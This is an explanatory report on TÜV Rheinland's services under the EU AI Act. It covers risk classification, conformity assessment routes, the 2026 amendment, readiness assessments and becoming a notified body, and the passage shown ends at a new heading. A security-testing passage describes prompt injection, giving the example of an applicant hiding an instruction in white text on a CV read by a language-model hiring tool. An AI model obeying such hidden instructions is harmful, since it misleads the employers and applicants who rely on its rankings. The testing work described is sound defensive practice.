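# TÜV Rheinland and the EU AI Act: readiness assessments and the path to notified-body status

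## What the EU AI Act requires and who needs an outside assessor

TÜV Rheinland is a testing, inspection and certification company based in Cologne, Germany. Its engineers inspect vehicles, lifts and pressure equipment, test electrical goods and solar modules, and certify companies' management systems. TÜV Rheinland's *2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of 2.98 billion euros for 2025, 55.1% of it from outside Germany. The company's profile page lists about 29,210 employees for June 2026 and a single shareholder, the association TÜV Rheinland Berlin Brandenburg Pfalz e.V. TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association, and the name goes back to the societies that German industrialists founded in the nineteenth century after a series of steam-boiler explosions. Seven groups, including TÜV SÜD and TÜV NORD, now jointly own the trademark. Many people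 mistake them for state institutions. The groups are independent of each other and compete for the same customers, as their trademark association explains in TÜV's *Our members*. A buyer therefore can't infer what one TÜV company offers, or has permission to do, from what another does.

The company also sells services for the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. TÜV Rheinland's *Artificial Intelligence for Products* lists reviews of technical documentation, system tests, training, and assessment by a notified body, which is an independent assessor that a member state has designated for the purpose. Which of these services a customer legally needs depends on what its AI system does and which product, if any, the system is part of. The Act does not require an outside assessor for most high-risk uses.

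The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Union considerably changed its high-risk rules with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This regulation, called the 2026 amendment below, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Much published guidance predates it.

### Risk classes and the two ways into the high-risk class

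The Act bans some AI practices outright. The 2026 amendment extended the bans to AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and this addition has applied since 2 December 2026. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet a long list of requirements. Some lower-risk systems carry disclosure duties, such as marking synthetic images and audio. Most other systems carry hardly any duties beyond a general one, softened by the amendment, to support the AI literacy of staff. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build their own systems.

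Only the high-risk class needs a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a system meets the requirements. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describe two ways into that class. (All four work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, though they write in their own name.)

One way is through use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas:

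1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential services such as credit and social benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

A system for one of the uses listed under these headings is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register it in an EU database. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

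The other route to the high-risk class is through a product. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU product safety law listed in Annex I, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment for the product. A medical device in the lowest risk class can usually be sold without a notified body, so it is not high-risk by this route, whatever the AI inside it does. Jacobs and colleagues regard this as a flaw because the threshold comes from laws that deal with other hazards and, in their view, does not properly account for risks specific to AI.

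The Act's original text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses it in professional work. If the AI is a safety component in a product covered by Section A of Annex I, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider, so a lift maker has the provider's duties even if it buys the software from another company.

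### What counts as a safety component

The obligations of companies that build AI into products depend heavily on the definition of "safety component". The original definition covered components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The amendment keeps both categories but narrows the first. A component now fulfils a safety function only if the provider means it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

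Article 6(1b) partly reverses this narrowing. A system is a safety component despite the exclusion if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. For example, software that dispatches lift cars to shorten waiting times falls outside the definition if the worst it can do is send a car to the wrong floor, but it is a safety component if a fault could set a car moving while the doors are open. A provider therefore has to analyse how its system can fail as well as document its purpose.

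Another change helps makers of connected devices. Under Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment no longer makes a product's AI high-risk if the assessment is required only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with the radio spectrum.

### What a provider of a high-risk system must have

The requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 17 covers the quality management system. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, gives much the same list of what an assessment has to verify.

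- **Article 9:** a risk management system that runs through the whole life of the AI system.
- **Article 10:** data governance, so that training, validation and test data are suitable and representative, with checks for bias.
- **Article 11:** complete and current technical documentation.
- **Article 12:** automatic logging of events.
- **Article 13:** information that lets deployers understand the system and use it properly.
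- **Article 14:** a design that allows people to oversee it.
- **Article 15:** adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- **Article 17:** a quality management system for the provider's organisation.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply the technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Products under Section A of Annex I may also face fewer requirements. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that set out where an existing product law already gives equal or better protection and which of the Act's requirements can therefore no longer apply. Until then a maker of medical devices cannot know the final list of requirements, so it is prudent to plan for all of them.

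### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system. The table takes the rules for Annex III from *Article 43* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. For products, it uses the amended rules, though the Commission's page still shows the old wording. "Standards" here means harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or any common specifications issued by the Commission itself.

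| High-risk system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (hiring, exams, credit and so on) | Internal control (Annex VI of the Act) | None |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), provider has applied standards in full | Provider chooses internal control or the Annex VII procedure | Notified body, if the provider chooses Annex VII |
| Annex III, point 1, standards missing or applied only in part | Annex VII: review of the quality management system and the technical documentation | Notified body |
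| Annex III, point 1, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where Annex VII applies | Annex VII | Market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
| Products and safety components under Annex I, Section A (medical devices, lifts, toys and so on) | The existing procedure of the product law, with the AI requirements added | Notified body, where the product law calls for one |
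| Products and safety components under Annex I, Section B (vehicles, aircraft, now machinery) | None under the AI Act | A matter for the sector's own law |

Under Article 43, providers of high-risk AI systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas must follow internal control, a procedure that does not involve a notified body. This applies, for example, to systems that rank job applicants or score loan applications. The provider checks its own quality management system, documentation and development process against the requirements, then declares conformity on its own responsibility. It may have good commercial reasons to pay TÜV Rheinland or another party to review the work first, but the resulting report or certificate is voluntary and does not replace the provider's own assessment.

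Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, to the other Annex III areas by delegated act, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The belief is also too broad for products. Some laws in Section A let a manufacturer choose a route without a third party if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer keeps this choice when the product contains a high-risk AI system, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Recital 20 adds that Article 6(1) does not automatically require a notified body for such products. Where a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure. Medical devices are the most likely to need an outside assessor, because a medical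 device is normally classed as high-risk only if it already needs a notified body under the medical device rules. The AI assessment then becomes part of the device assessment.

Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which a commercial notified body can have a role under the Act. But when a provider builds a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities and the Annex VII procedure applies, the market surveillance authority assesses the system, and the provider cannot choose another assessor. In this field, that authority will normally be a data protection authority. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. A provider that has applied the standards in full may still opt for internal control, even for a police system, and then nobody outside the company assesses the system before it goes into use.

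The rules differ for systems that the AI Office, the Commission's AI authority, supervises directly. These include most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider pays it directly.

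Providers usually choose and pay their own assessors. Jacobs and colleagues report that legal scholars object to leaving conformity assessment to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. This objection applies to TÜV Rheinland as much as to its competitors. It has little bearing on hiring or credit systems, where the provider does the assessment itself.

Whichever assessment route the provider used, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, the resulting changes are exempt only if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

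### Machinery moves to Section B

Until July 2026, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, was listed in Section A of Annex I, so the AI Act's requirements would have applied directly to AI safety components in industrial robots, presses and similar equipment. The amendment moved the regulation to Section B. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products in Section B, and the AI requirements for them have to come through the sector's own legislation.

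For machines, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (unrelated to Annex III of the AI Act). The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious-incident reporting, and ensure a consistent level of protection. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has AI standards of its own, manufacturers can rely on the standards made for the AI Act.

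A machine builder should therefore expect obligations close to those listed above, but the Commission has not yet adopted the text that will contain them. The Machinery Regulation alone determines whether a notified body has to examine the machine. Older guidance is wrong on this point. The VDE guide of February 2026 lists machinery, along with medical devices, as a Section A case, and TÜV Rheinland still includes machinery among the products for which it offers combined assessments.

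### When the rules apply, and why they are late

The high-risk requirements apply to systems in the Annex III areas from 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In recitals 2 and 40 of the amendment, the legislators attribute the postponement more to public bodies and standard-setters than to companies. The standards meant to show providers how to comply are late, as are the common specifications and other guidance. Member states have been slow to set up their national authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. In the legislators' view, keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs by more than the date justified. Under the amendment, the Commission is to have the supporting material ready in good time, but the new dates are fixed,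 with no provision for moving them if the standards are late again.

Under Article 111(2), systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly. According to recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before that date can go on selling identical units afterwards without additional certification. A buyer in 2028 may therefore be offered a new copy of a hiring tool that no one, including the provider, has had to assess under the Act. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

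## What a TÜV Rheinland readiness assessment covers, step by step

TÜV Rheinland's consulting arm sells its readiness assessment as the "AI Fitness Check". TÜV Rheinland's *The EU AI Act and its impact* lists five parts: an inventory of the client's AI systems, a risk assessment, the requirements that apply, a gap analysis and a compliance roadmap. The company has published no price, duration, client name or sample report for the assessment, and anyone interested has to ask for an initial consultation. It also doesn't list the documents a client must provide, though the Act's classification rules largely determine what the consultants will need.

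A readiness report has no legal effect. No authority has to accept it, and it does not replace the conformity assessment. Companies use it internally to decide what to fix first.

TÜV Rheinland's subsidiary TÜV Rheinland i-sec has a second readiness offer with a similar name, described in its flyer *IT-Compliance Readiness Assessment*. It covers the AI Act alongside the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act and the NIS 2 rules on network security, and focuses on a company's general compliance management, including its roles, policies, risk analysis and reporting. The first appointment is free, and again there is no public price. A company that mainly wants to know whether its hiring tool is high-risk probably needs the Fitness Check instead.

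### Inventory

For the inventory, the client supplies software lists, vendor contracts, product descriptions and access to people who know what each department actually uses. It should get back a register with one entry per AI system, listing the system's purpose, supplier, users and the people it affects. Each entry should also give the date the first unit went on the market or into service, because without it the client can't show that an older system falls under the exemption in Article 111(2).

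The most common failure is leaving an AI system off the register. A vendor may have added an AI function to an accounting or HR package in a routine update, or a department may pay for a tool from its own budget. Engineers manage the software inside the company's own products, and it may never appear in the IT department's records. The later steps cover only what is in the register, so consultants should check it against purchasing records and product documentation as well as interviews.

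### Risk assessment

Next, the consultants assign each system a risk class. The client has to supply the system's intended purpose, as it appears in instructions and sales material. If the system is a component of a product, the client also has to supply an analysis of what happens when the component fails.

TÜV Rheinland's page gives two different sets of risk classes. The English text uses high, medium and low, while a German answer further down uses unacceptable, high, limited and minimal, which is the usual summary of the Act. "Medium" has no legal meaning, so a client should insist that every entry cite a provision, such as "Annex III, point 4" or "Article 6(1)".

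Exemptions under Article 6(3) are another weak spot. A consultant might mark a system in an Annex III area as "low" because it only prepares a decision that a person then takes. That may be right, but the exemption requires documented reasoning, and a one-word entry in a spreadsheet doesn't provide it. Under Recital 22 of the EU's 2026 amendment, national authorities should be able to request this documentation. The amendment shortened only the provider's entry in the EU database.

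A company can first try this step for free with the AI Act Risk Navigator, an online questionnaire from TÜV AI.Lab. The lab, a joint venture that TÜV Rheinland and four other TÜV companies founded in October 2023, develops test methods and conformity criteria for AI. TÜV SÜD wrote in September 2025 that users answer multiple-choice questions with references to the legal text and receive a risk class and the corresponding requirements, but that the tool does not replace a legal evaluation. This description predates the amendment, so anyone classifying a product component should first check that the questions reflect the new definition of a safety component.

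Bundesnetzagentur (2025), the German network regulator, also offers an interactive "compliance compass" that indicates whether the Act applies to a system and whether it could be high-risk or prohibited. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* give practical examples of what is in and out of scope. The Commission put a draft of the guidelines out for consultation until 23 July 2026.

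### Applicable requirements

The requirements depend on the client's role as much as on the risk class. A provider must comply with Articles 9 to 15 and 17. A deployer has a shorter list of duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs under its control and inform workers before using the system on them. To determine the client's role, consultants need the contracts, the branding and a record of any changes the client has made to bought software.

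TÜV Rheinland's product page, as of 17 July 2026, appears to assign the technical file and product labelling to deployers, but for a high-risk system the provider is responsible for both. A company that simply buys a hiring tool could end up paying for documentation that its vendor should produce.

The opposite mistake is likely to cost more. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An HR department that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants gives it a high-risk purpose, perhaps without telling anyone.

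Once the high-risk rules apply to the system (for a hiring tool, from 2 December 2027), the original vendor must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the vendor clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The consultants therefore have to read the vendor's terms before promising that it will supply the missing documents. The amendment spelled out these cooperation duties and made breaches of them punishable by fines.

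### Gap analysis and roadmap

For the gap analysis, the client provides test results, data records, logs, manuals and any quality management system it already has. In return, it receives a list of missing measures for each AI system. The analysis loses most of its value if the consultants accept a document's title as proof of its contents. For example, a "bias policy" that no one has applied to a data set does not close the gap. The report should also name the benchmark used and its version, because the harmonised standards are not finished and a comparison with a draft can go out of date.

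The roadmap turns the list into tasks with dates, owners and, ideally, costs. Some of the texts it depends on don't exist yet. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale, with a template for the monitoring plan. The second deadline is only three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

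It makes sense to start with work that later guidance can't make redundant. A company can rewrite a manual in a few weeks, but it can't reconstruct logs it never kept, and it may be unable to trace where old training data came from once the people who collected it have left.

### An illustration: four systems in one company

Suppose a manufacturer makes medical equipment and packaging machines. It built its own CV-screening tool and runs a customer chatbot under its own name. Its diagnostic imaging device marks suspected tumours on scans, and one of its machines predicts when bearings will need replacing. The company and all findings about it are invented.

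| System | Class | Route | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | High-risk (Annex III, point 4) | Internal control, no notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Customer chatbot | Not high-risk, but with disclosure duties (Article 50) | No conformity assessment | 2 August 2026 |
| Diagnostic imaging device | High-risk (Article 6(1)), because the device needs a notified body under medical device law | Medical device procedure, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
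| Maintenance prediction, used only to schedule service | Not high-risk | No AI conformity assessment | No high-risk rules |
| Maintenance prediction, where a fault would endanger people | Safety component, and high-risk if the machine needs a third-party assessment | Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |

The chatbot is the only one of the four whose duties already apply, although Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* lists customer service chatbots among the applications with few or no rules. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. If the chatbot generates text, its output also needs a machine-readable marking. Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add this marking.

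The maintenance function takes up two rows because its class depends on what a wrong prediction can do. If the machine only stops and the packaging line loses an afternoon, the function counts as performance optimisation. The class changes if the company trusts the predictions enough to drop its fixed inspections, and a worn bearing could then throw metal at an operator. To classify the function, the consultants need the machine's risk analysis as well as a description of the software.

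Even then they have no final text to compare the machine with. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined twelve EU product laws and found AI-specific requirements only in the machinery law, which covers just individual aspects of AI. TÜV AI.Lab used this finding to argue against taking sectors out of the Act, but the legislators moved machinery to Section B. Until the Commission adds AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, Articles 9 to 15 of the Act are the best available substitute to use in a gap analysis.

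For the CV tool the Act's requirements are known. The company built the tool and puts it into service under its own name, so it has the provider's duties. A short gap table might look like this:

| Article | What the company has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A general IT risk register | An analysis of risks to applicants, updated over the tool's life |
| 10, data governance | Six years of past hiring decisions as training data | Records of the data's origin and checks for bias |
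| 11, technical documentation | Developers' notes | A complete file with the contents listed in Annex IV |
| 12, logging | Server logs of crashes | Logs that let someone trace how the tool ranked an applicant |
| 13, information for deployers | A manual that explains the buttons | Accuracy figures, known limits and foreseeable misuse |
| 14, human oversight | Recruiters see a ranked list | A way to override the ranking, and training against over-reliance on it |
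| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | One accuracy figure from the launch | Repeated tests, including tests with manipulated CVs |
| 17, quality management | A certified general quality system | Procedures for data, monitoring after launch and serious incidents |

The Article 10 gap is harder to close than it appears in the table. To find out whether the tool disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin or with a disability, the company may need sensitive data that it normally can't process. The new Article 4a allows this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, aren't sufficient. The company must restrict access to the sensitive data, delete them afterwards and record why it needed them. Its data protection officer should therefore see this part of the roadmap before the data scientists start.

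Management could also lawfully leave all eight gaps open if the tool goes into service before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards, because the exemption for older systems would then apply. A consultant may be reluctant to point this out. Applicants would still face the same risks.

### The ceiling on fines

TÜV Rheinland tells prospective clients that fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, but that ceiling applies to prohibited practices. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the ceiling is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the manufacturer in the illustration has a turnover of 800 million euros, its ceiling for these breaches is 24 million euros, or 3% of turnover.

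The amendment caps fines for small mid-caps at the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher, as was already the case for small and medium-sized companies. A small mid-cap with a turnover of 120 million euros therefore faces a maximum fine of 3.6 million euros (3% of turnover), down from 15 million under the old rule. To qualify, a company must meet the definition in Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099, which doesn't depend on turnover alone. The lower cap doesn't apply to fines for prohibited practices. The fine table on TÜV Rheinland's product page dates from shortly before the amendment took effect and gives only the "whichever is higher" rule.

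### Services that follow the report

TÜV Rheinland Consulting offers to close the gaps it finds. Its consultants set up governance structures and risk controls, help with documentation and train staff. Later they can run internal audits and track changes in the law for the client. They also sell an "AI vision and strategy", which is ordinary management consulting that the Act does not require. A client that might later want a certificate from the same group should ask early whether the consulting work would prevent it.

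Part of the follow-on work is preparation for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. It concerns how an organisation governs its AI. In TÜV Rheinland's *Why ISO/IEC 42001 matters for your organization*, the path has five stages:

1. a pre-audit of the current state
2. an implementation plan
3. technical and organisational controls
4. internal audits
5. certification

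There are free checklists, including one for companies already certified in information security and privacy management. Here TÜV Rheinland does name reference cases: Unico, a software provider, and Trully, a Mexican fraud-detection company. TÜV Rheinland (2026) reports that its Japanese subsidiary became the first body in Japan accredited for this certification, effective 14 January 2026. TÜV Rheinland's *Building Trust in AI* (2026) describes a seminar where speakers from NTT DATA and Uniadex presented their companies' experience with certification, though it isn't clear who had certified them.

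Such a certificate would help the CV tool mostly with the Article 17 row. It gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, and a model can still be biased under a well-run management system.

The product division works on the systems themselves. It offers reviews of technical documentation, relevant to Article 11, and stress and functional tests of accuracy and reliability, relevant to Article 15. It also offers real-world testing where the Act permits it. The amendment extended that permission to products under Section A of Annex I, so the imaging device could now qualify, although medical device law still applies to any trial.

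Security testing is the most concrete of these services. TÜV Rheinland's *KI-Systeme effektiv absichern* (2025) describes penetration tests in which specialists attack a generative AI system under controlled conditions. One attack they try is prompt injection, which uses written input to make the model misbehave or reveal confidential information. If the CV tool uses a language model, an applicant could try this by hiding an instruction in white text on a white page. The testers use both black-box methods, which require no inside knowledge of the system, and grey-box methods, which require some.

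Customers may also come across certificates that sound more official than they are. In Shenzhen, TÜV Rheinland (2025) presented an "AI compliance certification" aligned with the EU AI Act, and its competitor TÜV SÜD sells an "Attestation of Conformity". Both are private products. TÜV SÜD also claims in its announcement that AI in higher risk classes must go to a notified body, which is wrong for most Annex III systems, including the CV tool.

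### Training and the new literacy duty

Training is the only part of the offer with public prices. TÜV Rheinland's *AI-Coordinator (TÜV)* course, which covers AI basics and project management, cost 2,375 euros before VAT in June 2026. Its *AI-Representative (TÜV)* course, for people responsible for legal compliance, cost 2,605 euros in December. Each course has 24 teaching units and leads to an exam by PersCert TÜV, the group's certification body for individuals. The certificates last three years. To renew, holders must have kept working in the field and taken at least eight more units of training.

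TÜV Rheinland's *Nachfrage nach KI-Weiterbildung steigt* (2025) reports that the number of AI courses grew from about 20 in 2024 to about 50, with roughly 1,000 participants in 2025 up to November. It attributes the demand partly to Article 4 of the Act, which at the time required companies to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

That reason is now weaker because the amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Training is still an obvious way to comply, and people who oversee a high-risk system need to be competent to do so. But the Act doesn't require a TÜV certificate, and a short internal course on the tools staff use may be enough for many companies.

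### What to check in an existing report

As of 20 March 2026, TÜV Rheinland's consulting page told companies that the Act would apply in full in August 2026 and that all employees who use AI must have the necessary competence. This was a fair summary of the law at the time, but both points have been out of date since 27 July, and a prospective client should check whether the company has corrected them. Its advice on machinery has also become outdated. At a robotics conference in September 2025, an expert from TÜV Rheinland (2025) listed machinery among the products to which the Act applies.

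Reports from that period may contain the same errors. A company that already holds one should ask which version of the law the consultants used, then check these points:

- **Deadlines.** A roadmap that aims at August 2026 for hiring or credit systems, or August 2027 for products, uses the old dates.
- **Safety components.** Any classification under the old definition needs a second look.
- **Machinery.** A plan for direct compliance with the AI Act needs revision.
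- **Sensitive data.** A reference to Article 10(5) as the basis for bias testing is a sure sign of an old text, because the amendment deleted that paragraph and replaced it with Article 4a.
- **Vendor contracts.** An older report won't cover the more detailed list of what a vendor must hand over once the high-risk rules apply.
- **Image and video generators.** The new ban on sexual images of real people without their consent also covers systems not intended for that purpose, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An inventory from before the amendment may list such a generator as minimal risk.

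## How TÜV Rheinland could become a notified body for AI

TÜV Rheinland has no known designation under the AI Act, and it is not known to have applied for one or publicly said that it will. It lists "Third-party Notified Body assessment" among its AI Act services, but it doesn't claim on its product page that any company in the group already has the designation this would require. Some websites name it as a designated AI body, but they have no authority on the matter. The European Commission has to publish the list of bodies notified under the Act, with their identification numbers and permitted activities, according to its *Article 35* page. Its online register of notified bodies is NANDO, and a customer should look there for the exact company named in the offer.

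### What the company has asked lawmakers for

TÜV Rheinland comes closest to a statement of intent in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public register of lobbying. In the entry *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), it asks lawmakers to extend existing notifications under product laws to cover AI, and to avoid "double notification". A body that already certifies medical devices would then not have to qualify a second time for the AI inside them.

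An entry from March 2026, *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, concerns the German implementing law. In it, the company asks for legal and planning certainty for notified bodies, for example on the criteria for accreditation and notification. In a June 2026 entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, it calls for workable designation procedures and a rapid build-up of national testing and surveillance structures. It also opposes any simplification that would lower protection for consumers, safety and fundamental rights.

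TÜV Rheinland is probably interested in designation, since a company without that interest would be unlikely to lobby on such details. But none of the entries commits it to applying, and all of them support the interests of a business that earns its money from third-party testing.

### From accreditation to notification

The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. TÜV Rheinland could therefore apply now, well before any product needs the assessment. Many online copies of the relevant articles are out of date. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording together.

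The applicant first collects evidence of its competence, usually an accreditation certificate in which the national accreditation body attests that the applicant meets Article 31. Under Article 29, a body without a certificate can submit other documentary evidence instead, and a body designated under other EU laws can reuse the documents from those designations.

A conformity assessment body applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established, according to DATUREX's *Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*. A German company can't apply to a faster authority abroad, though a group with subsidiaries in several member states can choose which subsidiary applies. The application describes the assessment activities, the procedures the body wants to carry out and the types of AI system for which it claims competence.

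The applicant must then show that it meets the requirements of Article 31. It must be a legal entity under a member state's law, be independent, keep clients' information confidential and have liability insurance. It also needs permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and computing behind them, and the Act's requirements. It may use outside experts, but it must have enough expertise of its own to judge their work. The expertise requirement is probably the hardest for TÜV Rheinland to meet, because it built its business on testing equipment such as boilers and lifts.

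If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. The notification gives full details of the activities, procedures and types of AI systems, along with the attestation of competence, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure*. The Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, or two months if it includes other evidence instead. The body may start work only if none of them objects.

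### The codes that limit a designation

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI system. The 2026 amendment added Annex XIV, a list of codes that applicants and authorities must use to describe the scope.

| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | Products under Annex I, Section A, with one code per law: for example 0104 for lifts, 0106 for radio equipment, 0111 for medical devices and 0112 for in vitro diagnostics |
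| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, on signals and audio, on text, or on images and video, and systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
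| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The AIP and AIB codes describe where the system is used, and the AIH codes describe the technology. According to recital 43 of the amendment, the combination is meant to ensure that a body is fully competent for the systems it assesses.

An imaging device that marks suspected tumours would fall under AIP 0111 and AIH 0204. If the manufacturer later added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the device would also involve AIH 0301, and a body without that code would not be competent to assess the new function. A manufacturer should therefore compare a body's codes with both its current product and its product plans for the next few years.

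### The German authorities

Germany has no single notifying authority for AI. Under section 3 of its implementing law, the KI-MIG, the authority that already notifies bodies under a Section A product law also notifies them for AI in products covered by that law (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

The offices that already assess and monitor applicants under each product law continue to do so for AI. For medical devices, this is the ZLG in Bonn, a joint office of the German states. Its counterpart in Munich, the ZLS, handles lifts, pressure equipment and several other product groups, and the Bundesnetzagentur handles radio equipment.

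Biometric systems have no product law to build on, so the KI-MIG splits the work. DAkkS, the national accreditation body, assesses the applicants. The notifying authority will be whichever authority Germany names for market surveillance under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Until Germany names it, the Federal Office for Information Security does the job. (Germans abbreviate this office as BSI, but it has no connection with the British certification company BSI.)

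German authorities can attach conditions or a time limit to an authorisation and can reserve the right to revoke it. For difficult decisions, they can ask a new AI competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur for help.

The KI-MIG entered into force on 29 July 2026, as Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced, almost a year after the 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to name their authorities. Nineteen days earlier, the TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, was still calling for a rapid build-up of capable notification processes, according to a press release in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026).

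Staffing was also unsettled when the government presented its bill in March. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) estimated that the Federal Office for Information Security would need 13 posts for all its new tasks under the law, and left funding details to later budget rounds. The product authorities have years of experience with notified bodies, so an application for medical AI should involve fewer surprises than one for biometrics. At EU level, the Commission's proposal for the amendment, available on IPEX, included plans for guidelines on the competences and designation of assessment bodies.

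### The shortcut for existing notified bodies

TÜV Rheinland got part of what it had lobbied for. Under the amended Article 43(3), a body notified under a Section A law may assess high-risk AI systems in products before it has a designation under the AI Act. The condition is that an authority has already checked, as part of the existing notification, that the body meets four paragraphs of Article 31:

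- **31(4):** independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system
- **31(5):** no part in developing or marketing such systems, and no conflicting consultancy
- **31(10):** professional integrity and competence in the specific field
- **31(11):** enough in-house expertise, including staff who know the relevant types of AI

The body must then apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. The second notification that TÜV Rheinland wanted to avoid is therefore still required, though it should involve less work. A body designated under several Section A laws has to apply only once, and the result counts for all of them. Where the product law provides for it, the body can also combine both designations in a single application with one assessment. Recital 17 mentions the two medical device regulations as examples.

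The condition on AI staff could cause problems because many notifications predate the AI Act, so the original assessors can't have checked anyone against Article 31(11). An authority might accept an equivalent check under the product law or a more recent reassessment, but the amendment doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A manufacturer that wants to use the shortcut should ask the body for written confirmation that its authority considers all four points covered.

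Recital 18 describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which takes it to late January 2028. On that reading, it would expire six months before the high-risk rules for products start to apply on 2 August 2028, and would help only manufacturers that want an early assessment.

Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power, so a body that applies in time can arguably carry on while its authority decides. This reading seems the better one because an article outweighs a recital in EU law, but relying on it for a product launch would be risky for a manufacturer. It is safer to use a body that will have its full designation by August 2028. Recital 18 also clarifies that a body can still apply after the January deadline.

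### Which TÜV Rheinland companies could use it

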